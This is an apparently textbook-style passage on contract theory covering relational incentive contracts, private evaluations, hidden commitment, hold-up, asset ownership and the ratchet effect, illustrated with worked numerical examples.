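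Lorne Carmichael objected in 1985 that employers have other ways to motivate people, so high wages and unemployment need not follow. One is a discretionary bonus. Bull (1987), in *The Existence of Self-Enforcing Implicit Contracts*, showed how a promise of such a bonus can be credible. An employer who cheats one worker loses the trust of the firm's other workers, so the promise can hold even though each worker stays for a limited time.

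These models each began with a particular kind of contract. In *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) instead worked out everything that an employer and a worker can achieve when a court can verify only employment and payments. They found that the worker will perform if and only if the two parties' combined future gain from staying together is at least as large as the cost of performing, regardless of who receives the gain.

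### Levin's model

In MacLeod and Malcomson's model, both parties see exactly how well the worker performs. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) added luck and hidden costs, so the theory could address the same problems as the one-shot model. Each period of Levin's model runs as follows:

1. The principal offers a salary, which a court will enforce, and promises a bonus that depends on results, which no court will enforce.
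2. The agent accepts, or both parties take their outside options for the period.
3. The agent learns how costly effort is at the moment and decides how hard to work.
4. Output appears. It depends on effort and perhaps on luck.
5. The principal pays the salary and decides whether to pay the promised bonus. The bonus can also be negative, in which case the agent decides whether to pay a fine.
6. The parties continue into the next period or separate.

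Both parties care only about their average income, net of the cost of effort, and both discount the future by the factor δ. Legal enforcement of the salary is convenient but not necessary because, as MacLeod and Malcomson point out, the principal could pay the salary at the start of the period, and an agent who did not receive it would not work.

Let u and π be what the agent and the principal expect to earn per period if both keep their promises, and let ū and π̄ be their outside options. Together they earn s = u + π inside the relationship and s̄ = ū + π̄ outside it, so the relationship surplus is s − s̄. Either party can walk away, so the worst punishment for breaking a promise is being left with one's outside option. With discount factor δ, a gain of 1 in every period from the next one onwards is worth δ/(1 − δ) today.

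The principal is most tempted to break the promise when the bonus due is the highest one, b_max. The principal will pay it if

δ/(1 − δ) × (π − π̄) ≥ b_max.

The agent is most tempted when the bonus is the lowest one, b_min, because this may be a fine. The agent will pay if

δ/(1 − δ) × (u − ū) ≥ −b_min.

Adding the two conditions gives

δ/(1 − δ) × (s − s̄) ≥ b_max − b_min.

The salary is the same after every result, so the right-hand side is also the spread between the highest and lowest promised pay. This spread cannot exceed the discounted value of the future relationship surplus, a condition economists call the dynamic enforcement constraint. If it holds, the parties can choose a salary that gives each of them enough of the future surplus to keep their promises. The argument holds only if both parties are risk-neutral, as Malcomson (2010) stresses in a survey also called *Relational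 Incentive Contracts*, because only then can they shift the surplus between them without changing its size.

### A worked example

Suppose effort costs the agent 4 and produces 10 for the owner, who can see whether the agent worked. The agent's outside option is 3 and the owner's is 1. Together they earn 10 − 4 = 6 inside the relationship and 4 outside it, so the surplus is 2 per period. The bonus must be at least 4 to cover the cost of effort. The constraint is therefore 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, which holds if δ is at least 2/3.

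Now suppose the result depends partly on luck. The agent either succeeds, which is worth 12.5 to the owner, or fails, which is worth nothing. Effort raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8, so expected output under effort is still 10 and the surplus is still 2. The owner sees only the result. Because effort now raises the chance of earning the bonus by just 0.5, the bonus has to be 4/0.5 = 8. The constraint becomes 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 8, so δ must be at least 4/5. Neither party minds risk, so noise does harm here because it forces the owner to promise a larger bonus, which is more tempting to withhold. Malcomson's survey gives a parallel result for inspections. If effort determines the result but the owner checks it only half the time, the future surplus must again be worth at least 8.

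Better outside options also make cooperation harder. If they added up to 5 instead of 4, the surplus would halve, and δ would have to be at least 4/5 even when the owner can see effort. In a market where both parties could immediately replace each other with an equally good partner, there would be no surplus, so no promise would hold.

Suppose the owner can again see the agent's work, but the agent can now vary effort, producing any output q at a cost of q²/25, so that an output of 10 still costs 4. The efficient output is 12.5, and the parties can sustain it if δ is at least about 0.74. At δ = 2/3 they can sustain at most 10, and at δ = 0.64 only 8. Below 0.64 they cannot sustain any cooperation, because a lower output would reduce the value of continuing the relationship by more than it reduced the temptation to shirk. A small fall in patience or in the expected length of a relationship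 can therefore end cooperation that looked secure.

### Why the terms need not change

Rogerson showed that when the agent is risk-averse, the best enforceable contract makes pay depend on past results. Levin proved that the best relational contract can instead be stationary, meaning that it offers the same terms in every period, whatever happened before.

Suppose an agreement rewards a success today with a raise of 1 in every later period. If δ is 0.8, the raise is worth 4 to the agent today and costs the owner 4. The owner could instead pay the 4 immediately and leave the later terms unchanged. The agent would have the same incentive to succeed, and the owner would have no stronger reason to break the promise, because the amount given up is the same. The parties can make this substitution after every possible result, so they can start each period on whichever terms produce the largest surplus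 and use immediate payments alone to reward and punish.

Each step depends on an assumption. A risk-averse agent would prefer the raise to the lump sum, which is why Rogerson's contract has memory. If the agent has no money for fines, or the principal cannot afford a large bonus, the parties may have to settle their debts through later terms. Watson cites a 2017 model by Jin Li, Niko Matouschek and Michael Powell in which limits on transfers make the relationship change over time. The agent must also be able to see how the principal judged the work and whether the principal has kept every promise. The two parties must also begin with the same information. If they do not yet know whether they can rely on each other, relationships may start with small stakes and grow.

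Levin's theorem also allows other contracts that do equally well, so a firm that gives raises for past success does not contradict it. The theorem matters mainly because it shows that a simple agreement can be enough, whereas simplicity was hard to explain in the theory of long enforceable contracts.

### Why pay has two levels

If results are noisy and the spread of pay is limited, the parties need to get as much incentive as possible from that spread. A risk-neutral agent has the strongest incentive to work if the owner pays the highest credible amount after every result that hard work makes more likely, and the lowest after all the others. Any payment in between would weaken the incentive. Levin showed that, under standard conditions on how effort affects output, an optimal contract therefore has just two levels of pay, with the higher one paid when output is above a cutoff.

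Suppose output is normally distributed and effort, which costs the worker 4, raises its average by one standard deviation. The best cutoff for paying a bonus is halfway between the two averages. Effort then raises the chance of a bonus from 31 to 69 percent, and a bonus of about 10.4 is enough to make effort worthwhile. If the owner rewards only exceptional results, more than one standard deviation above the average for a hard worker, the bonus has to be about 29. If the owner instead punishes only very bad results, more than two standard deviations below that average, the fine has to be the same size.

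The constraint therefore rules out Mirrlees's contract. In the example with a cutoff at six standard deviations, the fine was about 37, while the surplus was about 0.26 per period. An agent who had to pay this fine voluntarily would leave unless the future relationship was worth more than 140 periods of that surplus.

But the result doesn't fit well with how people behave near a quota. Levin's agent chooses effort once per period, so the model leaves out the coasting and delayed orders that can occur when pay depends on a threshold and people can watch their total grow. If the future of the relationship is valuable enough, the dynamic enforcement constraint does not bind, and the parties can choose smoother pay without losing effort.

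### Why different agents may get the same task

Limited promises also make it harder to adapt the work to the agent's circumstances. Suppose easy and hard months are equally likely, and the owner can see how well the agent works but not which kind of month it is.

| | Value to the owner | Cost in an easy month | Cost in a hard month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard work | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Thorough work | 14 | 6 | 10 |

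Thorough work in easy months and standard work in hard ones would be efficient. To get standard work in a hard month, the owner must pay 5 more for it than for shirking. Thorough work costs 3 more than standard work in an easy month, so the owner must pay a further 3 for it, which makes the total spread in pay 8. With outside options of 4 and an average surplus of 2.5, this requires a δ of at least 0.76. If the owner asks for standard work every month, the surplus falls to 2 and the spread to 5, so a δ of 0.71 is enough. Between those values of δ, the parties do best with standard work every month, although both know that this standard is too low in easy months.

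Levin proved the general version for costs that vary continuously. If the efficient arrangement can't be achieved, the best contract may require the same effort whatever the agent's costs, or the same effort from all agents below a certain cost and less from those above it. A uniform job standard can therefore be the best response to weak enforcement, even when the employer knows that people's costs differ.

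In a 1988 model, MacLeod and Malcomson found a similar grouping among workers with permanent differences in cost. Workers start in the lowest of several ranks and are promoted if they perform well. Each rises to the highest rank whose standard is worth meeting, so the employer learns only the range in which a worker's cost lies. Promotion requires a higher standard than staying in the same rank, so workers work hardest while they are trying to move up and then ease off. This resembles the "Peter Principle" that people rise until they reach a level where they do less well.

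### High wages or bonuses

In the example with visible effort, the owner can motivate the agent with a high salary and the threat of dismissal, or with a low salary and a bonus. At δ = 2/3, a gain of 1 in each future period is worth 2 today, and all three contracts below work.

| Salary | Bonus for work | Agent's gain over outside option | Owner's gain over outside option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
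| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

With a salary of 9, the agent works to keep a job that is better than the alternative. With a salary of 3, the job is no better than the alternative, so the agent works for the bonus, and the owner pays it to keep a profitable agent. In every row, an agent who shirks loses 4 in total, exactly the cost of effort, and an owner who withholds the bonus loses as much as they save. None of the contracts works at a lower δ.

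Employers might also ask agents to post a bond that they forfeit on dismissal. MacLeod and Malcomson showed that this does not extend what the parties can achieve. The bond gives the agent more to lose by shirking, but it gives the employer an equally large reason to dismiss a diligent agent and keep the money. (A court cannot tell who was at fault, since either party can make the other's position intolerable and call the result a resignation or a dismissal.)

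The choice between wages and bonuses affects the labour market. If workers receive the surplus, unemployed workers would prefer to have a job, so unemployment is involuntary. If employers receive it, employers with vacancies would like to fill them at current pay. Unverifiable effort can therefore lead to the unemployment in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, but it does not always do so.

In a retrospective with the same title as their 1989 article, MacLeod and Malcomson (2023) describe a later attempt to predict which form of pay will arise. If everyone on the scarcer side of the market finds a partner, a person on that side who breaks a promise can find another immediately and loses nothing. The surplus must therefore go to the more plentiful side. When jobs are expensive to create, as in heavy industry, workers outnumber jobs and employers pay efficiency wages. When jobs are cheap to create,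 employers outnumber workers and pay bonuses. Their examples are Henry Ford's five-dollar day for efficiency wages and sales staff for bonuses. The sales example is weak support, because a court can often verify sales. They also cite more relevant evidence from US survey data, in which MacLeod and Daniel Parent found that jobs with bonus pay involved more oversight and jobs with commissions involved less. This makes sense if somebody has to judge the work before paying a discretionary bonus.

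Wages and bonuses are no longer equivalent when luck affects the outcome. If the owner sees only success or failure and dismisses the agent after every failure, even a diligent agent lasts five periods on average. With the earlier probabilities, and if both parties take their outside options after a dismissal, this scheme requires a δ of at least 0.95, compared with 0.8 for a bonus. The parties could instead keep the high salary and replace dismissal with a fine of 8 after each failure, which again requires a δ of only 0.8. Few employees would accept such a fine, so bonuses have a practical advantage where good workers often fail.

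### The problem of many equilibria

Repeated dealing can sustain mutual distrust as well as cooperation. MacLeod and Malcomson found that a whole market can be stuck in distrust, with both unemployed workers and unfilled jobs, even though everyone knows which agreements would benefit both parties. They suggest that some markets in poor countries may be missing for this reason, and that financial markets in the City of London depend on a history that gave people reason to trust.

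However favourable the parties' expectations, the promised spread of pay cannot exceed the value of the future surplus. Within that limit, the theory permits both cooperation and its absence, so critics can fairly object that it predicts little. Economists usually assume that the parties find the best agreement available to them. Malcomson treats this as an empirical question, and experiments by Jordi Brandts and MacLeod give reasons to doubt it. In simple games, people often followed a recommended equilibrium even when another would have been better for everybody. In complicated games with several stages, they frequently departed from the recommendation.

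Parties to real agreements also have to notice situations they never discussed. In these models, a strategy specifies what to do after every possible event. The business people in Macaulay's survey instead used their relationships partly as a substitute for planning, and expected to work things out later. MacLeod and Malcomson concede that the models do not cover this use of relationships. They cite work by Lisa Bernstein and Brad Peterson suggesting that unforeseen events are a major reason relational contracts fail.

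### Would the parties forgive each other?

So far, the threat of ending the relationship has enforced every promise. But once someone has broken a promise, ending the relationship hurts both parties, and they could gain by making up and starting again. If they expect to do so, the threat isn't credible and can't enforce the original promise.

Levin's answer was to punish the offender without reducing the surplus. An agreement is strongly optimal if, after any history, even one in which somebody cheated, the parties continue on terms that produce the largest sustainable surplus. Suppose δ = 2/3 and the owner and agent normally use the middle contract in the table, with a salary of 6 and a bonus of 2. If the owner withholds the bonus, they switch to the salary of 9, which leaves the owner no better off than without the relationship. If the agent shirks, they switch to the salary of 3 and the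 bonus of 4. In either case, the agent keeps working and the joint income is still 6, so they cannot both gain by returning to the old terms, because the party who now receives the whole surplus would have to give some of it up.

Eric van Damme had used the same idea for the repeated prisoners' dilemma in 1989, and MacLeod and Malcomson write that they did not see this solution at the time. The solution relies on money to transfer the surplus between the parties without shrinking it. When one party is risk-averse, there may be no agreement that survives renegotiation in this sense. The solution also assumes that the injured party has enough bargaining power to insist on the new terms, and that both parties agree on who broke the promise.

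## When the parties see different things

In the relational contracts of the previous section, each party can see whether the other has cheated, so the threat of punishment is enough to make both keep their promises, and nobody has to carry it out. Real relationships, however, include disputed appraisals, withheld bonuses and resignations. The theory can explain these if one party knows something the other does not. For example, an owner may be the only one who can judge the work, or who knows whether the firm intends to stay. Even the best agreement then involves some conflict, and its terms may change as the parties learn.

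### Performance that only the owner can judge

The earlier agent succeeds with probability 0.8 when working and 0.3 when not, and needs a bonus of 8 for success to justify an effort cost of 4. If only the owner sees the result, the owner can save the 8 by calling a success a failure, and the agent cannot tell the lie from bad luck. Fuchs (2005), in *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, gives the example of an analyst's report. The analyst and the boss can both count its pages, but only the boss knows how useful they were.

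The owner will report honestly only if a bad report brings the owner no gain. But the agent has no reason to work unless a failure leaves the agent worse off by 8. A failure must therefore leave the two together 8 poorer. Lang (2023) notes that Malcomson and Carmichael recognized in the 1980s that such contracts need payments to a third party.

Firms rarely give money away to prove their honesty, but they do dismiss people, which destroys the relationship's future surplus. In a 2003 article, Levin derived the best contract that relies on dismissal when the owner reveals each result immediately. The agent gets a constant wage and risks dismissal after a bad result.

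In the example, the relationship surplus is 2 per period, and a wage of 9 gives all of it to the agent. The owner earns 1 with or without this agent, and so has nothing to gain from lying. Let V be the value of the job to the agent beyond the outside option, and φ the probability of dismissal after a failure. The agent works if φδV = 8. Even a diligent agent fails 20 percent of the time, which makes the expected loss 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 per period. Therefore

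V = 2 − 1.6 + δV, or V = 0.4/(1 − δ).

Putting this value of V into φδV = 8 gives φ = 20(1 − δ)/δ. Since φ cannot exceed 1, δ must again be at least about 0.95.

More patience does not reduce the loss. At δ = 0.99 the owner dismisses the agent after about one failure in five, and at δ = 0.999 after one in fifty. But the job is then worth ten times as much, so each dismissal destroys ten times as much value. At any δ the parties keep only 0.4 of a possible 2. If both could see the results, they would keep all of it whenever δ is at least 0.8.

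### Rarer reviews

The owner can do better by judging several periods together. Suppose the owner reviews the work every second period, says nothing in between, and punishes only an agent who failed both times. A diligent agent fails twice with probability 0.04, and an agent who shirks in the first period does so with probability 0.14. A punishment worth 40 is enough to deter that shirking, since 0.1 × 40 = 4. The expected loss is 0.04 × 40 = 1.6, the same as before, but it now secures two periods of effort instead of one. At δ = 0.99, the surplus the parties keep rises from 0.4 to about 1.2 per period.

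Fuchs proved that, for any job of fixed length, value is lost only after the worst possible record, and the expected loss depends on neither the length of the job nor the discount factor. In an open-ended relationship the punishment is dismissal, so the loss cannot exceed what the relationship is worth. Punishing only three failures out of three would require a loss of 200, and at δ = 0.99 the job is worth less than that. The owner would also have to dismiss some agents with better records, which reduces the saving. Longer reviews therefore require more patience, but very patient parties can come as close to full efficiency as they like by lengthening the reviews.

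The owner must stay silent because an agent who heard that the first period had gone well would know that this review could no longer end in dismissal, and would stop working. Fuchs showed that the parties lose nothing by using a constant wage and giving no feedback until the agent is dismissed.

An agent's own sense of how the work went can reduce surplus, just as feedback can. Chan and Zheng (2009) found that the loss of surplus grows as the two parties' evaluations become more closely correlated. In the example, an agent who could see every result would need a new threat in every period, and the loss would return to 1.6 per period. Chan and Zheng also found that, of two agents with the same number of good evaluations, the one who improved should do better than the one who declined, because otherwise early success would make later effort pointless.

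MacLeod (2003), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, found the opposite effect of correlation in a one-period model. An agent who thinks an appraisal is unfair can retaliate at some cost to the firm, which keeps the firm honest. The more closely the two parties' opinions agree, the less often an honest appraisal leads to conflict. Correlated opinions therefore help keep the firm honest, but over several periods they also let the agent infer when it is safe to reduce effort. The optimal contract in MacLeod's model compresses pay more than a contract based on verifiable results would. The model also implies that a worker who faces discrimination will perform worse as well as earn less, so studies that compare workers of equal performance may underestimate the discrimination.

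The evidence on subjective evaluation is mixed. Fuchs points to a survey in which only 5 percent of workers reported commissions or piece rates and 25 percent reported bonuses based on subjective measures, and to managers' well-documented reluctance to rate their staff. This evidence fits a theory of constant wages, but it also fits several other theories. Frequent, frank appraisals are harder to reconcile with constant wages. Firms may use them because feedback helps people improve, a benefit these models leave out. A cleaner test would be to study firms that began to appraise staff more often without giving them anything useful to learn. If effort rose at those firms and dismissals did not, the theory would be wrong.

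Fuchs also describes avoiding the loss by making two agents compete. Each period, the owner must award a prize of 16 to one of them. If one agent works, effort raises the other's chance of winning from 25 to 50 percent, which is just enough to cover the cost of that effort. The owner pays 16 whoever wins, so lying saves the owner nothing and no value is lost, but the scheme requires an owner who has no favourites.

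### How much the firm values the relationship

Workers may see the results perfectly and still not know how much the firm cares about the future. Halac (2012), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, studied a firm whose outside option is fixed at either low or high, where only the firm knows which. A firm with a high outside option might be planning to close the factory and start a new business elsewhere.

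A simplified version with visible effort shows the problem. Standard work is worth 8 to the firm and costs the worker 2, while thorough work is worth 14 and costs 7. The worker's outside option is 3, and the firm's is 1 if it is committed or 2 if it is footloose. The firm offers a salary of 3 and a bonus that covers the cost of effort. At δ = 0.75, a gain of 1 in every period starting with the next is worth 3 today.

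The committed firm earns 4 per period from thorough work, 3 more than its outside option. Its future gain of 9 exceeds the bonus of 7, so it will pay. The footloose firm's future gain from the same arrangement is only 6, so it would keep the bonus. If the worker knew this, the footloose firm could get only standard work, with a profit of 3 per period and a total value of 12. If the worker mistook it for a committed firm, it could promise the bonus of 7, receive thorough work, keep the money and leave. It would then earn 11 at once and 2 in every later period, for a total value of 17.

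A firm that makes the offers therefore wants to understate its outside option. A firm whose outside option really is poor cannot prove this by offering generous terms, because a firm with a better one would be even more willing to offer them. Halac proved that the choice of contract never fully reveals the firm's type, whichever party makes the offers. The type becomes clear only when one party breaks a promise or turns down an offer.

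If the worker is 90 percent sure that the firm is committed, both kinds of firm can still offer the contract for thorough work. The bonus must rise to about 7.8 to make up for the 10 percent risk that the firm won't pay it. The committed firm pays the bonus and gets a total value of 15.2, more than the 12 it would get from standard work. The footloose firm defaults and the relationship ends. The best available agreement allows for this breakdown because the parties can avoid it only by settling for standard work.

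Below 78 percent confidence, the bonus would have to exceed 9, which is more than even a committed firm would pay. Halac found that the parties may then build confidence in stages. A footloose firm sometimes pays a bonus so that it can withhold a larger one later. If incentives start far below the efficient level, bonuses and effort rise over time and the fixed wage falls. The probability of default also rises, even though the workers are becoming more confident. If confidence starts even lower, both kinds of firm offer weak incentives permanently.

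When the workers make the offers, they would leave a committed firm with 1 per period and a footloose one with 2, so the committed firm now gains by overstating its outside option. At δ = 0.75, the workers can't make a demand that only a committed firm would accept. A committed firm that accepts will get 1 in every later period, and one that refuses will get 2. Refusing is worth an extra 3 in the future, so a committed firm would accept only an offer that left it with at least 4 this period, and a footloose firm would accept that offer too. Halac showed that such a demand can separate the two types only if δ is at most 1/2. If the parties are more patient than that, the workers learn nothing from a strike threat, and wages and effort both stay low.

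Some evidence supports the two opposite temptations. Halac cites accounting research in which firms with large unwritten obligations to workers tended to choose methods that raised reported income, while firms facing powerful unions made their profits look smaller. Lenders and tax rules also affect accounting, so this evidence is only suggestive. First Boston and Goldman Sachs unexpectedly cut discretionary bonuses, and IBM gave up its unwritten no-layoff policy in the 1990s. Eastman Kodak instead put severance pay into a formal plan when restructuring and takeover rumours made its workers doubt the company's future.

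The model depends on the firm's private circumstances persisting. If its outside option changed at random every period, today's value would not help predict tomorrow's, and no firm would default. Halac also assumes that people may end the relationship over a broken promise but not over hard bargaining. Evidence of relationships where bonuses grew while the risk of default fell steadily from the start would count against her account of firms with bargaining power.

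### Can hidden commitment earn anything?

Halac's committed firm gains from its commitment because she looks for the best agreements the parties could reach. Hongcheng Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, concludes that a committed party may gain nothing. In Li's example, a borrower offers an interest rate r and an investor chooses an amount i to invest. The project is worth 2i to the borrower, and investing costs the investor i + i²/2. The borrower then either repays i(1 + r) or defaults and loses an endowment whose size only the borrower knows.

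Suppose that 80 percent of borrowers are strong, with an endowment well above 0.3, and the others are weak, with an endowment of 0.1. In one possible outcome, all borrowers offer 50 percent interest and the investor puts in 0.2. Strong borrowers then repay 0.3 and keep 0.1, while weak ones default and keep 0.3.

A strong borrower could upset this outcome by offering slightly less than 20 percent. An investor who was sure of repayment would still put in almost 0.2, and the strong borrower would earn about 0.16. A weak borrower would default at either rate, so it would gain nothing from the lower rate and would lose from the slightly smaller investment. Under a standard rule called the Intuitive Criterion, the investor must not attribute an unexpected offer to someone who could only lose by making it. The investor therefore concludes that the borrower is strong, which rules out the original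 outcome. In the only outcome that satisfies the criterion, every borrower offers about 9 percent, the rate a weak borrower can credibly promise. Each earns about 0.083, so weak and strong borrowers both do worse than before.

Li's model has one transaction, and a court imposes the penalties, so the model does not directly refute results about repeated relationships. Li suggests that private information matters in the earlier models either because dealings are repeated or because of how economists select among the possible outcomes. Li's model predicts that terms depend only on the weakest type in a group, not on how common that type is, and that nobody defaults because of hidden weakness. Lenders who charge similar-looking borrowers according to the group's average default rate are evidence against this prediction.

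### Temporary shocks

A firm may also know more about this month's demand than its workers do. Malcomson (2015), in *Relational Incentive Contracts with Productivity Shocks*, added demand shocks of this kind to Levin's model. A good month raises the value of effort today but does not change the future value of the relationship, so the largest bonus the firm can credibly promise does not grow. If all agents have the same costs and the firm is already promising that maximum, extra demand has no effect on unverifiable effort, and the firm uses overtime or new staff instead.

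When agents' costs also vary from month to month and the firm cannot see them, getting more effort from some agents in a good month leaves less incentive for others. If costs are uniformly distributed and effort differs among agents, those with the lowest costs work less when their work is most valuable, and those with high costs work more. Malcomson found that this still holds when only the principal sees the shock, provided the marginal cost of effort rises steeply enough to make honest reporting worthwhile. All of these results depend on shocks that do not persist. It would be evidence against the theory if care and helpfulness regularly rose with temporary demand in firms that were already promising as much as they could.

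Jin Li and Niko Matouschek (2013) study a firm for which paying bonuses is sometimes unusually expensive, for example because cash is short, and whose workers cannot check whether this is true. If workers always accepted this excuse, the firm would always use it. Skipping a bonus must therefore hurt the firm later, so in the model's best contract the workers respond by reducing effort. This conflict worsens gradually over a run of bad periods. Once paying is no longer unusually expensive, the firm pays what it owes and effort recovers immediately. The conflict deters the firm from making false excuses, and it occurs even when nobody has cheated. Slow recoveries after a firm had paid in full would contradict the model, as would workers who kept up their effort through repeated missed bonuses.

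### Routines and changing terms

Early in a relationship, the parties may not know what good performance looks like. In Sylvain Chassang's *Building Routines* (2010), one party does not know when and how the other can be useful. If nothing useful happens, the reason may be laziness or a lack of opportunity, so cooperation at first requires punishments that sometimes hit a party who did nothing wrong. As the two gain experience together, the uninformed party learns which actions to expect and can monitor them directly, and the wasteful punishments stop.

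But each new action requires another costly period of learning. At some point the parties do better to repeat what they already know, even if they suspect that something better exists. Two relationships that began in identical circumstances can therefore settle into different lasting routines, depending on which opportunities turned up first. This may explain why similar firms have lasting differences in productivity. The explanation assumes that outsiders cannot simply teach the better routine, and it would be much weaker if firms quickly converged after a consultant or a new manager showed them what others did.

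Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2013), in *A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement*, found a similar path in trade between a buyer and a seller whose costs are constant but unknown to the buyer. Courts award damages for breach, but only up to a limit. To get low-cost sellers to reveal their costs, the buyer must offer them large orders on attractive terms. A high-cost seller might accept those terms, take the early profits and then breach. The buyer prevents this by starting with smaller orders and delaying the rewards, so quantities and prices grow at first and then level off. If the buyer knew the seller's costs, both would be constant from the start. Equally strong growth in relationships where the buyer already knew those costs would therefore need another explanation. Researchers can test this with data on the age of trading relationships.

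Terms can also change without anyone learning about a partner's character. In *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers*, Kuang, Liu and Wei (2025) consider a firm that pays an expert to train a possible replacement. There are no hidden types, but the firm sees the training one period late. The firm has no reason to pay once the expert has taught everything, and the expert has no reason to teach after receiving the money, so the training has to proceed in steps. The firm wants the next step, so after each one it compensates the expert for all the income that step will cost them.

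In the paper's numerical example, the novice's knowledge s runs from 0 to 1, the firm earns s per period, the expert earns 0.6 − 0.5s², and δ is 0.8. The novice reaches 0.4 after the first period, 0.5 after the second and 0.56 after the third. The firm pays 0.4 for the first step, which is exactly what the second step will be worth to the firm. Knowledge approaches 0.8 but never reaches it, because the firm could not credibly promise enough to buy the rest. With these payoffs the limit equals δ, so more patience raises it, but the novice never learns everything. With some other payoffs, sufficiently patient parties do transfer all the knowledge in the long run, though still gradually.

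Kuang and colleagues compare this with General Motors' joint venture with the Chinese carmaker SAIC. The venture began in 1997, and SAIC launched its own brand, Roewe, in 2006. In 2012 GM was still withholding some of its most valuable technology while receiving tax and land benefits. The slow transfer fits the model, though learning to build cars takes years under any contract. Full payment before any teaching, or payments that continued long after the teaching had stopped, would be better evidence against the model. If the expert has a fixed retirement date, the model instead predicts that the expert will teach everything by the last day, because a trained novice cannot hurt an expert who has left.

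## Third explanation: bargains that will be reopened

In the third explanation, the parties cannot foresee or write down every situation that might arise, and they cannot credibly promise never to bargain again. Their contracts are therefore short and full of gaps, and economists call them incomplete. The parties negotiate when something comes up that the contract does not cover, or that both would now rather handle differently. The result depends largely on who owns the equipment or has the authority to decide.

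### What it costs to write a contract

Hart and Holmstrom list four costs of contracting: thinking of what might happen, agreeing what to do about it, writing the agreement down clearly enough for a court, and enforcing it. Someone who rents a concert hall may agree on a price and forget about fire. If the hall burns down, a court has to decide whether its owner owes damages. They write that almost every contract dispute that reaches the courts concerns a gap like this.

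Yet some contracts are long and detailed. Paul Joskow found that some agreements between power stations and neighbouring coal mines ran for fifty years, with formulas linking the price of coal to costs. Some employment contracts, by contrast, are just a spoken promise of a job at the current wage. *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008) tries to explain which terms people bother to write.

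A firm that wants a guard to search bags during security alerts can write one clause describing both the search and the alert, or give the guard a written instruction for the current situation and amend it whenever an alert begins or ends. If describing the search costs 1 and describing the alert costs 3, the full clause has a one-time cost of 4. If an alert begins or ends with probability q each period and the discount factor δ is 0.95, the simple instruction costs 1 + 19q on average, so the full clause is cheaper when q is above 16 percent. At a δ of 0.8, it is cheaper only when q is above 75 percent.

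In Battigalli and Maggi's fuller model, too, contracts have more conditional clauses where circumstances change often and where the relationship is likely to last. The parties may also begin with a simple clause and replace it later, which could explain why many supply contracts in the US natural gas industry gained conditional clauses over time. They may leave some duties unwritten, usually those that burden the agent least, because the agent has little to gain by neglecting them. Battigalli and Maggi concentrate on writing costs so small that the parties still reach the efficient outcome, but larger gaps in the contract can do more harm.

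### Investing before the price is settled

Suppose that next year a buyer will need a part that is worth 20 to it and that nobody else wants. The supplier can make the part for 14, or for 4 if it first spends 6 on training its staff. They have not agreed on a price, and when they do they will split the gain from trade equally.

| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of making the part | 14 | 4 |
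| Gain from trade | 6 | 16 |
| Price | 17 | 12 |
| Supplier's profit after paying for training | 3 | 2 |

Training its staff would cost the supplier 6 and save 10, but the supplier would keep only half of the saving, so it does not train them. Economists call this the hold-up problem. An advance payment from the buyer would not solve it, because the supplier would have the money whether or not it trained anyone.

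A price of 15 fixed in advance would solve the problem, since the supplier would then earn 5 with training and 1 without. But fixed prices fail when an investment also benefits the other party. In an example from Hart and Holmstrom, a power station and a coal mine can each make an investment that costs 1.9. If one has already invested, the other's investment is worth 1 to each of them. The joint gain of 2 exceeds the cost, but at a fixed price the investor gets only 1. The contract cannot require the investment, because no court can verify it.

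In some cases, the parties could get around this by choosing a price at which trade breaks down unless both have invested. The threat would work if they could stick to it. But if one of them fails to invest, both still gain from trading, so they will agree on a new price. A clause that fines them for renegotiating doesn't help, because they can cancel the whole contract, including the fine. If they promise the fine to an outsider, the outsider will accept a smaller sum to waive it.

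The same difficulty affects employment. A contract might prescribe a long layoff in bad times so that the firm has no reason to pretend that times are bad. After the first day of the layoff, the firm and the worker would both rather end it.

### Control over assets

Oliver Williamson, and separately Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian, argued in the 1970s that firms merge with their suppliers partly to avoid hold-up. Their argument left open why a merger should change anyone's behaviour. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart answered in 1986 that the owner of an asset decides on every use of it that the contract does not cover, and Hart and John Moore extended this answer in 1990. Ownership therefore determines what each party can do if negotiations fail, and so how much each gains from investing.

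In the example, suppose other firms would now pay 16 for the part, and the buyer can spend 3 on a redesign that raises its own value for the part from 20 to 25. If the supplier owns the plant, it can always sell elsewhere at 16 and keeps the entire saving of 10 from training, so it trains its staff. The buyer would get only half of the extra 5 from its redesign, which is less than the redesign costs, so it does not go ahead.

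If the buyer owns the plant, it can hire someone else to run it at the old cost of 14. The buyer now keeps the whole benefit of the redesign and pays for it. The supplier would get 5 from training that costs 6, so it does not train.

| Owner of the plant | Supplier trains staff | Buyer redesigns | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Yes | No | 10 |
| Buyer | No | Yes | 8 |

Neither arrangement reaches the 12 that the parties would get if both invested. The supplier should own the plant here because its investment matters more. If the redesign were more valuable, the buyer should own it. Ownership can also encourage the wrong kind of effort, such as spending money to impress other customers just to bargain harder. Hart and Holmstrom (2002), in *Theory of firm scope*, note that it may then be best to take assets away from someone to improve their incentives.

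### The ratchet effect

Renegotiation also causes trouble when the agent has hidden information. Suppose a government commissions one project a year for two years, and each year pays the contractor's costs plus a fee. The government sees the final cost but does not know whether the contractor is efficient or how hard the contractor tried to save money. The effort needed to reach each of three final costs burdens efficient and inefficient contractors as follows.

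| | Burden of reaching 16 | Burden of reaching 18 | Burden of reaching 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient contractor | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Inefficient contractor | 4.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The best targets are 16 for the efficient contractor and 18 for the inefficient one. If the government learns in the first year which kind it has hired, it will offer a fee of 2 in the second year, which just covers the contractor's burden. An efficient contractor that had passed for an inefficient one would get the same fee for reaching the easier target of 18, and make a profit of 1.5.

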